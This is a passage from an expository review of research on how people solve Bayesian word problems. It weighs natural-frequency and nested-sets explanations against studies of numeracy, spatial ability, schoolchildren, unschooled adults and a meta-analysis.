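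The suspicion is partly justified here. If a specialised process may depend on any general resource, then Yin's memory load and Sirota's intelligence test can't count against it, and Brase needs some other prediction about ability. One could come from Brase's suggestion, quoted by Fenwick and colleagues, that numeracy and spatial ability measure how well people can turn a written problem into a representation that suits the mind. A problem in percentages needs far more of this translation than one that already gives the counts, so on this reading ability should matter more with percentages. But in Lesage's and Sirota's studies cognitive reflection mattered only with natural frequencies, and Chapman and Liu found a larger numeracy gap with natural frequencies too.

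This does not settle the matter, because the floor effect shrinks the differences between people of higher and lower ability on percentage problems, where Brase's reading predicts the largest differences. A fairer test would use percentage problems that a good share of people can solve, such as Macchi's partitive versions. If ability mattered more for these than for the same problems stated in counts, that would support the translation idea.

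The nested-sets account has a similar weakness, because other theories also imply that ability should matter. Ayal and Beyth-Marom's theory, in which difficulty depends on the number of mental steps, implies that abler people should do better in either format. So does the theory that people must choose from a toolbox of rules. To support nested sets in particular, researchers would have to show that ability helps people see how the groups fit together, not just do the sums.

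## Which abilities still matter when they are measured together?

Numeracy, cognitive reflection, intelligence and working memory each predicted success in at least one early study. But most of those studies measured only one or two abilities, and people who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. A researcher who measures only cognitive reflection will therefore credit it with some of the effect of numeracy.

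The overlap is especially large for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Sobkow describes its overlap with numeracy and intelligence as substantial. Sinayev and Peters calculated two scores from the test. They took any answer other than the appealing wrong one as a sign that the person had checked, and the share of those answers that were correct as a sign of numerical ability. Numerical ability largely accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions. In experiments published in 2020, maths problems with no appealing wrong answer predicted people's reasoning as well as problems that have one, like the bat-and-ball problem, provided they were equally good tests of maths.

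In a study of 331 people, Burgoyne (2021, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*) found that working memory correlated 0.44 with performance on tests of rational judgment. Attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task despite distractions, fully accounted for this relationship.

### How one ability can stand in for another

Statisticians deal with such overlap by asking how closely an ability goes with success among people who are equal on another ability. The answer is a partial correlation. Suppose, with invented figures, that cognitive reflection correlates 0.30 with success on Bayesian problems, that numeracy correlates 0.40 with success, and that reflection and numeracy correlate 0.50 with each other. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) Then the partial correlation between reflection and success, with numeracy held constant,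 is:

[0.30 − (0.50 × 0.40)] / √[(1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.40²)] = 0.10 / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.13

The product 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 is the correlation that reflection would have with success if numeracy were the only thing connecting them. Subtracting it from 0.30 leaves 0.10, and the division adjusts for the variation that numeracy already explains. The result is less than half of the original 0.30. The same calculation for numeracy, with reflection held constant, gives 0.30, so the correlation for numeracy falls much less.

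Someone who had measured only reflection would have found a correlation of 0.30 and might have concluded that Bayesian reasoning depends on checking one's first answer. A study of 100 people would detect a correlation of 0.30 about 86% of the time, but it would detect one of 0.13 only about 25% of the time. Researchers would need about 490 people to detect the smaller correlation 80% of the time. An ability that stops being a reliable predictor in a joint analysis may therefore still have a small effect of its own.

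An ability can also keep some predictive power without having its own effect, because short tests are imprecise. Suppose a third of the variation in the numeracy scores above is noise. To estimate the correlations with a perfect test, we divide them by the square root of the share that isn't noise, √0.67 = 0.82. Numeracy then correlates 0.49 with success and 0.61 with reflection. The product of these is 0.30, which equals the correlation between reflection and success. Numeracy would therefore explain that whole correlation, and reflection's remaining 0.13 would come only from the imprecise measurement of numeracy.

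Holding one ability constant can also remove part of another ability's effect. If reflective people become numerate because they check their work at school, then reflection helps them partly by making them numerate, and a partial correlation that controls for numeracy leaves this out. It measures only whether more reflective people do better than less reflective people who are equally numerate.

### Numeracy and number formats

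In 2012, Hill and Brase failed to replicate Chapman and Liu's interaction across three studies, which used Bayesian problems, scenarios in which people had to judge a risk, and problems about cumulative probability. Cumulative probability is the chance that something happens at least once over repeated exposures. For example, a 1% yearly risk of flooding comes to about 10% over ten years, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

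They found no consistent interaction between numeracy and format in these problems either.

Brase and Hill consider this kind of result consistent with the ecological rationality account. If frequencies had helped only people with high or only people with low numeracy, the benefit might have been a by-product of skill with numbers, with no need for an evolutionary explanation. But we'd also expect a benefit of the same size for everyone if people analyse the groups in both formats, as Sirota and colleagues propose. The missing interaction therefore doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. It might be more informative to ask which abilities predict success.

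### Spatial ability

Visuospatial ability is skill at picturing shapes and positions and working out how they would look if moved. It could matter for Bayesian problems because people often solve them by drawing diagrams or, like the physician's daughter in Munich, trees.

In a 2013 study that Brase and Hill review, Kellen, Chan and Fang gave people statistical problems in words or with Venn diagrams, which show groups as overlapping circles. On simple problems, the diagrams made people with low spatial ability do worse and made no difference to those with high spatial ability. On complex problems, the diagrams helped only people with high spatial ability. These results suggest that spatial ability matters because people need it to read diagrams.

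Brase and Hill reached a different conclusion in 2017. One of their tests of spatial ability, the *Water Level Task*, has seven questions about a glass half full of water. The person looks at pictures of the glass tilted at an angle and picks the one in which the water looks right. The surface of the water stays level however far the glass tilts, but some people choose a picture in which it tilts too. The questions require no calculation and hardly any reading, so if the scores predict success on Bayesian problems, arithmetic isn't the reason.

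The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that spatial ability, much like numeracy, predicted success in Brase and Hill's research. People with more of it did better whether or not the problems came with pictures, so it seems to do more than help people read diagrams. Presumably, some people also use it to picture the situation when they have only the text.

We can't tell from the correlation alone what they picture, which could be many individual women or two overlapping circles. The correlation could also reflect general intelligence, since people who do well on spatial tests tend to do well on other ability tests. To find out whether spatial ability matters in its own right, researchers have to measure it alongside other abilities in the same people.

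### Brase's three experiments

Brase measured these abilities together in three experiments, published in 2021 as *Which cognitive individual differences predict good Bayesian reasoning?* They covered numeracy, visuospatial ability, cognitive reflection, thinking styles, working-memory span and the understanding of sets. Numeracy and visuospatial ability were the best predictors of success. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies. A dash means that none of the studies described so far tested that ability.

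| Measure | Earlier studies | Brase's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | predicted success | one of the two best predictors |
| Visuospatial ability | predicted success | one of the two best predictors |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | predicted success, mainly with natural frequencies | kept some predictive power |
| Thinking-style questionnaires | mixed results | did not predict success |
| Working-memory span | natural frequencies reliably helped only high-span students | did not predict success |
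| Tests of understanding sets | – | did not predict success |

The result for thinking styles is a problem for the version of the nested-sets account that relies on dual-process theory. If clear sets work by prompting slow, analytical thinking, people who like such thinking should have an advantage. Sirota and colleagues had found such an advantage for people who preferred rational thinking. But the questionnaires don't measure how well people think, and the result doesn't affect Girotto and Gonzalez's version, which includes no claim about thinking styles.

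Cognitive reflection is harder to interpret. It may have kept some predictive power because checking one's first answer helps, or because the numeracy scores were imprecise, as in the example with the noisy test above. People also seem to rarely get a signal that their first answer needs checking. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, people rated the test results as about equally useful in percentages and in natural frequencies, although almost nobody could work out the answer from the percentages.

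The result for working memory can be reconciled with the experiments of Yin and colleagues, in which natural frequencies stopped helping students who had to remember a string of letters. A heavy memory load can leave anyone with too little capacity for a problem, whereas a span test only shows whether ordinary differences in capacity matter when people can give the problem their full attention. Numeracy and spatial tests also require some working memory, so an analysis that includes them will attribute part of working memory's effect to them, much as attention control accounted for that effect in Burgoyne's study.

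### Two explanations for the same result

Brase argues that the results favour the ecological rationality account, because the two best predictors are skills that help people turn a written problem into something closer to the cases they would meet in real life. Numeracy helps them see that 80% of 10 women is 8 women, and visuospatial ability helps them picture the women. On this view, the mind still uses its adapted way of handling counts, and the two skills supply it with information it can use. People who lack the skills may reason well about cases they have met but be unable to work out such cases from a text.

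This argument fixes a weakness in the ecological account, which is that over half of people fail with natural frequencies even though these are supposed to suit the mind. According to Brase, the failures occur before the adapted process begins, while people are still trying to understand the text. But this also makes the account harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any failure to trouble understanding the text and any success to the adapted process.

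A supporter of nested sets can agree that people form a mental picture from the text but disagree about what it contains. Johnson and Tubau point out that people can represent the relations in a Bayesian problem spatially, as groups inside other groups. Someone with good spatial ability may be better at holding this arrangement in mind, and someone with good numeracy may be better at keeping track of how large each group is. Both skills are useful for many tasks unrelated to counting animals or people, so they fit the claim that people solve these problems with general abilities at least as well as they fit the claim that the mind has a special way of handling frequencies.

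Schooling could also explain part of the result. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a study of 2,643 students, discusses the argument that people often fall for such puzzles because they lack knowledge that education would have provided. The items on a numeracy test resemble school exercises, and people who have done many of these have also practised finding numbers in a short text. Numeracy would then predict success even if neither an adapted process nor a special skill with sets were involved. The link between spatial ability and success is harder to explain this way because the water-level questions don't resemble school maths exercises.

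The best evidence in Brase's results against the nested-sets account is therefore that the tests of set understanding did not predict success. If numeracy and spatial ability help people mainly by making the sets clear, a good measure of set understanding should predict success at least as well as they do, and they should lose some of their predictive power when it is included in the analysis. Brase found the reverse, but how strongly this counts against the account depends on how well the tests measured the relevant understanding.

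### Were the tests of set understanding good enough?

Brase's *Set Theory Test* (2021) has 12 questions in mathematical notation, which the instructions explain. Four are about the union of two sets (everything that is in either set), four about the intersection (what the sets have in common), and four about the difference (what is in the first set but not the second). People apply these definitions to short lists of numbers. For instance, if A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {1, 2, 4, 5}, the intersection of A and B is {1, 2}.

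Brase's *Set Theory Test II (STT2)* has six questions with pictures. In the easiest, two circles overlap, with V and W only in the left one, Y and Z only in the right one, and X in the overlap. People choose which of five written descriptions fits the picture. The correct one puts V, W and X in the left-hand set and X, Y and Z in the right-hand set. Two of the wrong ones either leave X out of both sets or list only X. The last three questions have three circles.

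The tests match some statements of the nested-sets account quite closely. Barbey and Sloman, whom Johnson and Tubau quote, say the mind has a "domain general capacity to perform elementary set operations", and intersection and union are such operations. The second test also resembles the diagrams some researchers give people to help them solve Bayesian problems.

But a Bayesian problem requires something that neither test measures. None of the 18 questions has one set inside another or asks for a proportion. To make the example above Bayesian, we could ask what share of B's members are also in A. To get the answer, 2 out of 4, we have to find the intersection {1, 2} and then compare it with B, not with A or with all the numbers together. The test covers only the first step. Chapman and Liu's students who answered 55 out of 10,000 in the car problem got only the second step wrong, so they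 could well have got full marks on Brase's test.

The tests may also have been too easy. The instructions define every symbol and give an example of each operation, so a careful student should be able to answer most of the questions. If nearly everyone does well, the scores can't predict much, even if the ability is essential. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people pass a test of set understanding and 25 solve a Bayesian problem, and that nobody who fails the test solves the problem:

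| | Solved the problem | Did not solve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the set test | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Failed the set test | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Here understanding sets is necessary for success, but the correlation between passing the test and solving the problem is only 0.19, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a group of 100.

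Barbey and Sloman's account gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. They hold that people can generally reason about sets and that clear problems prompt them to do so. If so, people differ mainly in whether they realise that a problem is about sets, and those who read "this section asks about sets" in a test's instructions no longer have to realise it themselves. This idea fits the finding that the Slovak students did better on a chances problem after 15 short exercises about sets. They probably didn't learn any set theory from the exercises, but they may have become more likely to use what they already knew.

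Brase's null result suggests that basic skill with sets doesn't separate people who solve these problems from people who don't. Supporters of nested sets therefore can't explain differences in success just by saying that some people can't tell which things belong to which group. They need to claim that people differ in the harder step of choosing the right reference class, or in whether they think of the sets at all. That account is narrower than the one Brase set out to test, and neither of Brase's measures of set skill tests it.

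### Simpler wording

Johnson and Tubau's 2013 study bears on Brase's argument because it varied how much people had to read. Numeracy changed the benefit of natural frequencies only when the texts were long. Brase and Hill report that less numerate people also benefited when the texts were short. Simpler wording narrowed the gap between more and less numerate people.

A floor effect with the long texts explains part of this, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap narrowed. If higher numeracy always multiplies the odds of success by 4, as in the earlier example, the gap in percentage points grows until a third of the less numerate people succeed. If the gap narrows before then, the short texts raised the odds of success by a larger factor for less numerate people than for the others.

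Long texts therefore seem to be especially hard for less numerate people. This fits Brase's idea that numeracy helps people translate the text into a usable form, since a shorter text leaves less to translate. The visualization review similarly suggests that people with low numeracy rely more on how a problem is presented. But the difficulty with long texts fits the nested-sets account just as well, because a short text also makes it easier to see which groups matter. The extra sentences may also have made the problems hard for poor readers, whatever their numeracy.

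Natural frequencies didn't help with the hardest texts, which Johnson and Tubau saw as a possible problem for evolutionary accounts. Brase and Hill gave the same reply they gave to Chapman and Liu, that written problems are a poor guide to an evolved ability. This is a reasonable defence, but if the wording of a problem can completely hide the benefit of natural frequencies, experiments with word problems can't provide much evidence for or against an evolved ability.

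### How a study could separate the two readings

Researchers would first need a better test of set understanding. It should be hard enough that a good share of people fail, and it should test whether people can choose a reference class. It should also avoid numbers, because a test that resembled a Bayesian word problem too closely would predict success only because it was the same task. For instance, researchers could tell people that most players in a basketball league are tall and ask whether it follows that most tall people play in the league. Someone who answers yes has confused two reference classes, and poor arithmetic can't be the cause.

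The nested-sets reading would gain support if scores on such a test predicted success better than numeracy and spatial ability did, and those two abilities lost most of their predictive power once the test was included in the analysis. If the test again predicted nothing, Brase's argument would be much stronger.

It would also help to find out what people use spatial ability for. The two readings agree that people build a picture, but on Brase's reading it mainly contains individual cases, while on the nested-sets reading it mainly shows how the groups fit together. A researcher could therefore supply one part of the picture and see whether spatial ability becomes less important. Empty circles show the groups without any individuals. Scattered icons show individuals without sorting them into groups. If the same problem came with circles, with scattered icons or without a picture, the predictions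 would be:

| What comes with the text | Spatial ability helps people picture cases | Spatial ability helps people picture groups |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | predicts success strongly | predicts success strongly |
| Empty circles | still predicts it strongly | predicts it weakly |
| Scattered icons | predicts it weakly | still predicts it strongly |

Kellen and colleagues' results suggest that people need some spatial ability to read the pictures, so a fair comparison would need circles and icons that are equally easy to read. Brase and Hill found that spatial ability predicted success with and without pictures, but it could still matter much more in one condition than in the other.

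The study would need about 360 people in each condition, or nearly 1,100 across the three conditions in the table, to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.30 in one condition from a correlation of 0.10 in another. The problem would also have to be solvable for a fair share of people, to avoid another floor effect.

Even then, the researchers would know only which abilities are associated with success. *Beyond the status-quo* criticises research on individual differences for going little further than this and argues that psychologists need to find out how people of different ability think as they work on a problem. Fenwick and colleagues also recommend tracing people's reasoning step by step and comparing novices with mathematically trained experts, who may be able to solve even the percentage versions. People could write down their thoughts as they solve the problem, as Dewitt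 and colleagues' participants did. If those with high spatial ability mostly described groups, that would support the nested-sets reading; if they mostly converted the percentages into imagined women, it would support Brase's.

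## Can children and adults without schooling solve such problems?

Numeracy predicts success on Bayesian word problems, but people learn much of it at school, and almost all the adults in the experiments so far had years of schooling. To find out what people can do without schooling, psychologists have tested children who have not yet learned percentages, adults who never went to school, and even infants and apes. If these groups succeed, the ability they use doesn't depend on lessons in probability. But success alone doesn't show what kind of ability it is. A seven-year-old who solves a problem by counting pictures may be using a process that evolved for counting events or working out which pictures belong to which group.

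### Schoolchildren in Beijing

Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) wrote ten problems for children in *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems*. In one, a character called Pingping visits a village where 10 out of every 100 people lie. Of the 10 liars, 8 have a red nose, and so do 9 of the 90 people who don't lie. Pingping meets a group of people with red noses. How many of them will lie? The answer is 8 out of 17.

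The children came from ordinary Beijing schools and were in the fourth, fifth and sixth grades, with average ages a little under 10, 11 and 12. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the Bayesian one exactly, so a child who wrote 9 out of 17 got no credit.

With natural frequencies, fourth-graders solved 19% of the problems, fifth-graders 39% and sixth-graders 53%. Another 30 children got the same problems in percentages and solved none. Business students solved 76% with natural frequencies and just under half with percentages. The children had not yet studied percentages, and some of them answered that the probability was 160%. Their score of zero shows only that children can't use a notation they haven't learned, which neither account disputes.

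Individual children also did very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. In the second of the two studies, 16 of the 30 sixth-graders solved at least seven of the ten problems, and the other 14 solved two or fewer. Children at this age seem either to understand how the problems work or not to understand it at all.

### Icon arrays for seven-year-olds

Second-graders can count, but many still struggle with written numbers. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, argue that success depends on how well the display fits the number skills a child already has. To use percentages, a child must understand them and be able to multiply and add them. Natural frequencies require reading the numerals, picking out the two relevant ones and adding them, while an icon array requires only counting and knowing which icons to count.

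The researchers tested this on 242 children in Berlin, in two studies with the same six problems. In the magic wand problem, 5 of 20 pupils at Harry Potter's school have a magic wand. Four of these 5 also have a magic hat, as do 12 of the 15 pupils without a wand. How many of the pupils with a hat have a wand? The answer is 4 out of 16. An experimenter first read out a different problem and explained its solution. Half of the children then got the text alone, and the others got the text with a picture of the 20 pupils, grouped by whether they had a wand and whether they had a hat.

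Combining the two studies gives these shares of exactly correct answers:

| | Text with natural frequencies | Text and icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Second grade (average age about 7½) | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth grade (average age about 9½) | 34% | 59% |

Luck can't explain the second-graders' results. They got 130 of their 750 answers right, but would have got only seven or eight right if they had picked numbers from the text at random and sometimes added two of them. The children may have understood more than their scores show, because a child who chose the right icons but miscounted by one got no credit. Accepting such answers would add 7 percentage points for the second-graders with icons and 5 for the fourth-graders.

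Still, three-quarters of the second-graders' answers were wrong even with the picture, and the children had received a little teaching from the worked example. The picture let them count instead of reading numerals, but it also sorted the pupils into groups, so a supporter of the nested-sets account can accept nearly everything in this experiment. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, a child has to know what to count, which means seeing that the pupils with hats form the reference class.

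### The rules behind the wrong answers

Many of the children's errors followed a recognisable rule. The table shows each rule applied to the red-nose problem, and the share of all the children's answers to natural-frequency problems that followed it. A dash means the researchers did not report the rule.

| What the child compared | Answer to the red-nose problem | Beijing, grades 4–6 | Berlin, grade 2 | Berlin, grade 4 |
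|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars with red noses, out of all liars (the hit rate) | 8 of 10 | 2% | 22% | 17% |
| Liars, out of all villagers (the base rate) | 10 of 100 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Red noses, out of all villagers | 17 of 100 | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| All liars, out of all red noses | 10 of 17 | 12% | – | – |
| Liars with red noses, out of honest people with red noses | 8 of 9 | – | 7% | 8% |

In four of these five rules, the child chooses the wrong reference class. The exception, 10 of 17, was the most common rule in Beijing. It uses the right reference class, but its numerator includes two liars who don't have red noses. These are mistakes about which group is inside which, and a child who makes them may still be counting correctly.

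It is hard to say why children so often gave the hit rate as their answer in Berlin and so rarely in Beijing. The Beijing children were older than most of the Berlin children, but the Berlin fourth-graders were about as old as the youngest Beijing group and gave the hit rate far more often. Repeating the hit rate is also the typical adult error with percentages, so children don't simply outgrow it.

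### Children with dyscalculia

Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested 37 children diagnosed with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that makes arithmetic difficult. The children were in second to sixth grade and nearly 10 years old on average. For this study, the researchers removed all numerals from the icon-array version and wrote only that "some" pupils had a wand and "some" of those had a hat. The other version gave the four natural frequencies in words and numerals.

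The children solved 50% of the problems with icon arrays and 20% with natural frequencies. Fourth-graders without the disorder had solved 59% and 34%, though with slightly different materials. The children's teachers and therapists had expected them to fail every problem.

Before answering, each child circled in green all the pupils with a hat and crossed out in red those who also had a wand. With the icon array, the children marked the right pupils 77% of the time but gave the right answer only 50% of the time. Miscounting accounts for some of the gap, since accepting answers that were off by one would raise the 50% to 58%. In the remaining cases the children evidently had trouble turning the groups they had marked into "so many out of so many".

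The percentages are imprecise because there were only 20 children in one condition and 17 in the other. The diagnoses were also uncertain, as a second test confirmed only about half of them, although the children with confirmed diagnoses did no worse than the others. The study suggests that the children's difficulty was partly in reading numerals. It doesn't favor either account over the other, because the pictures again showed both the individuals and the groups.

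### Seventh-graders and a test of set relations

In their last study, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave eight problems in natural frequencies, without pictures, to 168 children in Osnabrück, Germany. The fifth-graders (average age 11) solved 35%, the sixth-graders 44% and the seventh-graders (average age 13) 63%. The fifth-graders did about as well as those in Beijing, so the Chinese results did not depend on unusually good mathematics teaching.

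The researchers also tested whether the children understood how the groups were related. One problem described a package of 100 cookies. In it, 14 of the 20 salty cookies and 24 of the other 80 are round. The children had to judge six statements, including "Most of the round cookies are salty" and "Most of the salty cookies are round". The first is false, because only 14 of the 38 round cookies are salty. The second is true, because 14 of the 20 salty cookies are round. Anyone who mixes up the two reference classes will get at least one of these two statements wrong.

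In each grade, the children who judged all six statements correctly solved 20 to 30 percentage points more of the Bayesian problems than the other children. Brase's tests of set understanding did not predict adults' success, but they never asked about one group as a share of another. The cookie statements come closer to this step, which Bayesian problems require. However, children with better mathematics grades also solved more problems, and the researchers did not report whether the statements predicted success among children with equal grades. The statements were also attached to a Bayesian problem, so they tested part of the same task.

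Half of the Osnabrück children got a question in two steps, which first asked how many cookies were round and then how many of those were salty. They solved about as many problems as the other children, an average of 3.8 out of 8 against 3.7. But Girotto and Gonzalez had found a gain of 35 to 40 points from two-step questions with French undergraduates. The ordinary question in Osnabrück may already have been helpful enough, since it left two blanks to fill in and referred to a pile of cookies.

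### Italian children, with frequencies and with chances

The Beijing results were not replicated everywhere. In *Children's quantitative Bayesian inferences from natural frequencies and number of chances*, Pighin, Girotto and Tentori (2017) gave Italian children five of Zhu and Gigerenzer's problems in natural frequencies, and only a tiny minority answered correctly. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, 75% of these fourth- to sixth-graders solved no problem at all, and even the adults in the study solved only 27% of the problems, a smaller share than the fifth-graders in Osnabrück. Gigerenzer and colleagues could not explain the difference. It means that natural frequencies don't reliably enable every ten-year-old to solve such problems.

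In their second experiment, Pighin and colleagues also used the chances format from the problem about Pierre's infection. As the nested-sets account predicts, the children's accuracy depended on the type of question, not on whether the numbers were natural frequencies or chances. The same group reached a similar conclusion about adults in *Another chance for good reasoning* (Pighin, Tentori and Girotto, 2017), where a significant portion of laypeople handled single-event problems worded as chances.

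The type of question changed the children's scores, so a floor effect is unlikely to have hidden a large difference between the formats. A small advantage for frequencies could still have gone unnoticed.

The finding is also less of a problem for the theory that Gigerenzer and colleagues published in 2021 than for the original evolutionary argument. If success depends on whether a child can read the numerals, pick out two of them and add them, then chances and natural frequencies require the same skills, and children should do equally well with both. However, this explanation no longer involves natural sampling.

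### Adults who never went to school

Children in all these studies attended school and could at least count. In *Probabilistic cognition in two indigenous Mayan groups*, Fontanari, Gonzalez and colleagues (2014) tested Kaqchikel and K'iche' adults in remote parts of Guatemala who had no formal education and could neither read nor use written numbers, so the researchers used coloured chips instead of word problems.

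In one task, people saw eight chips, five of one colour and three of another, and bet on the colour of the chip that the experimenter would draw. The experimenter then drew a chip, revealed only its shape and let them bet again. Girotto and Pighin (2015), in *Basic understanding of posterior probability*, describe the arrangement. Of the five red chips, four are round and one is square, while all three green chips are square. Red is the better bet at first. Once the experimenter mentions that the chip is square, green is better, because three of the four square chips are green. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, with a base rate of 3/8 for green:

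(3/8 × 1) / (3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 1/5) = (3/8) / (4/8) = 3/4

People don't need this calculation to bet correctly. They only have to set the round chips aside and compare three with one.

In other tasks, people chose which of two sets of chips was more likely to yield a winning chip, and predicted whether two chips drawn at random would have the same colour. When they compared a set with 25% winning chips to one with 75%, they did well even if the 25% set contained more winning chips in total. Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014) reports that the Maya adults performed as well as Maya schoolchildren aged 7 to 9 and Italian adults.

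The word "innate" in that headline overstates the results, because adults without schooling have had decades to learn from farming, trade and games. The tasks are also much easier than the mammography problem, since each bet has two possible answers and nobody has to produce a number. But the results show that people who have never been taught arithmetic or probability can revise a judgment in light of evidence.

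These findings also bear on the choice between the two accounts. Girotto and Pighin point out that betting on the chips is not a natural-frequency task. In natural sampling, a person might watch a chip being drawn and put back eight times, and count five red draws and three green ones. The Maya adults placed their first bet before anyone had drawn a chip, so they had to think about what could happen. Five-year-olds in Western countries also change their bets correctly when they learn the shape of the chip. Yet when experimenters ask young children to predict each of a series of draws from the same box, many name the colour they didn't name the time before.

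Girotto and Pighin find it hard to believe that the mind is specially prepared for observed frequencies if children do better before they have observed any. This is a good argument against the narrow form of the ecological account. Children's failure with repeated draws is weaker evidence, because a child who expects the colours to alternate may still have noticed that red comes up more often.

A defender of natural frequencies could reply that eight visible chips amount to an icon array, which Gigerenzer and colleagues treat as a picture of the results of natural sampling. But this reply weakens the link to natural sampling in the same way that calling Pierre's chances natural frequencies does.

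### Experience and description

Infants and apes can't read, so researchers show them objects. In work that Rakoczy and colleagues (2014) discuss, infants expected a random sample to resemble the population it came from. Rakoczy and colleagues concluded from their own research that this basic kind of intuitive statistics is older than the human species. Eckert and colleagues (2018) had 24 chimpanzees reason from containers holding different proportions of peanuts and carrot pieces, of which they preferred the peanuts. It seems odd that babies and chimpanzees can cope with proportions when doctors fail the mammography problem.

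Schulze and Hertwig addressed this contrast in a 2021 review. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The power of learning from experience*, researchers there compared numerous publications on the statistical intuitions of very different groups and attributed the contrast to the kinds of tasks the groups did. Infants and animals see the objects or events for themselves, whereas adults usually read a description of them in numbers. On this account, people do not get worse at statistics as they grow up. The explanation also fits an older change in findings about adults. In the 1960s, people who watched experimenters draw samples one item at a time came fairly close to Bayesian answers, though they gave the base rate slightly too much weight. Base-rate neglect became the standard finding in the 1970s, when psychologists switched mostly to written problems. Sirota, Navarrete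 and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, add that people who solve written problems also have to understand the text.

A later experiment compared experience and description in the same age groups, with 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults. Half of each group read problems in percentages. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled a deck of cards, each showing one case, and laid them out one by one on the table. The shares of Bayesian problems that each group solved were:

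| | Description in percentages | Experience with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 3% | 53% |
| Adults | 18% | 79% |

Children who saw the cards did far better than adults who read the percentages. If researchers had compared only those two groups, they might have concluded that people lose the ability as they grow up.

But the card version differed from the text version in much more than letting children see the cases one at a time. The experimenter also sorted the cards into the four possible combinations, left them all in view, and asked for the answer as a frequency. By the end, the child was looking at something much like an icon array. The Berlin fourth-graders, who were about the same age, solved 59% of their problems with a printed icon array. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that watching the cases arrive one at a time helps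 beyond seeing them sorted into groups.

Learning from cases without such sorting seems to help adults, but it doesn't guarantee a Bayesian answer. In a study by Armstrong, Spaniol and Persaud, which Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, 50 physicians in Toronto estimated what a positive test meant. Their estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points after seeing 100 patient cases, and by 33 points when given percentages. Girotto and Pighin cite an earlier experiment in which educated adults saw a series of medical records and still judged wrongly.

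The results for infants are also less secure than the contrast with adults suggests. Girotto, Fontanari and colleagues, in *Young children do not succeed in choice tasks that imply evaluating chances*, gave children aged 3 to 5 the kind of choice that infants handle well. The children chose well when they didn't have to estimate chances but had trouble when they did. An infant who looks longer at a surprising sample may have a much vaguer expectation than a child needs to choose correctly.

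### Which results favour which account

Few of these findings distinguish between the two accounts. The table lists the ones that come closest. In it, "frequency process" has its narrow sense of a process for cases that people have observed.

| Finding | An adapted process for observed frequencies | General reasoning about sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unschooled adults and five-year-olds bet correctly before any draw | does not predict it | predicts it |
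| Italian children did as well with chances as with frequencies | predicts better results with frequencies | predicts it |
| Children who understood the cookie statements solved more problems | does not predict it | predicts it |
| Physicians judged better after seeing cases than from percentages | predicts it | predicts it only if the cases made the groups clearer |
| Animals are sensitive to how often events happen | predicts it | makes no prediction |

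The animal findings are the strongest evidence that some process for tracking frequencies evolved long before people wrote numbers down. But they don't show that people use this process to solve word problems, because an animal that tracks how often a place yields food doesn't have to decide which of several written counts forms the reference class.

The errors of the youngest children suggest that both abilities are involved. Placì, Pighin and colleagues (2026), in *The development of probabilistic reasoning during early childhood*, found that many 3- and 4-year-olds simply chose the urn with more of the balls they wanted, whatever else was in it. These children compare quantities but don't relate them to the right total. Adults can also favour larger numbers when two ratios are equal, as Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019) report of a farming and foraging group in the Bolivian rainforest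 in *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population*. Liu and Su (2026), in *Understanding the Uncertainties*, propose that children's sense of probability rests on processing quantities and on logical inference. If they are right, a frequency process could supply the counts, but the child would still need to reason about sets to know which counts to compare.

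## Why do most people still fail with natural frequencies, and what does training change?

Many of the children in these studies failed even with natural frequencies, and so do most adults. To find out how much the format helps on average, two psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, presented an early version with 90 comparisons between probabilities and natural frequencies, taken from 30 papers. The article they published in 2017 has these average success rates, as Fenwick and colleagues report them:

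| | Text alone | Text with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability format | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

In the early version, natural frequencies had a smaller advantage, measured in odds, when both formats came with a picture. They multiplied the odds of success by about 7.6 without a picture and by about 2.5 with one. In percentage points, the table shows nearly the same advantage, 20 without a picture and 21 with one. Natural frequencies also had a smaller advantage with the short menu, which gives only the two numbers for the final division.

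The short-menu result fits the view that the number of operations matters. Supporters of nested sets can point out that a picture helps people with probabilities about as much as natural frequencies do (26% and 24%). But if a picture makes the sets clear, the strict nested-sets account doesn't explain why natural frequencies would add another 21 points. Its supporters could answer that some pictures make the sets clearer than others, and that a reader may still have to do more arithmetic with the percentages. An average over many kinds of picture can't show whether they are right.

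Neither account by itself explains why 76% of people fail with natural frequencies. Most people should be able to find the answer if the mind is prepared for counts, as the ecological rationality account holds, or if counts make the sets clear, as the nested-sets account holds.

Most people can do the final calculation in a natural-frequency problem. In one of seven experiments published in 2024, Sirota and colleagues gave 849 British adults a natural-frequency problem about a prenatal test, then asked them to work out "12 out of (12 + 799)", which is the same calculation without the story. Only 10.0% solved the word problem, but 86.7% solved the sum. The sum shows which numbers to use and which to add, so most failures must happen while people are deciding what to do with the numbers in the text.

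### Turning counts back into percentages

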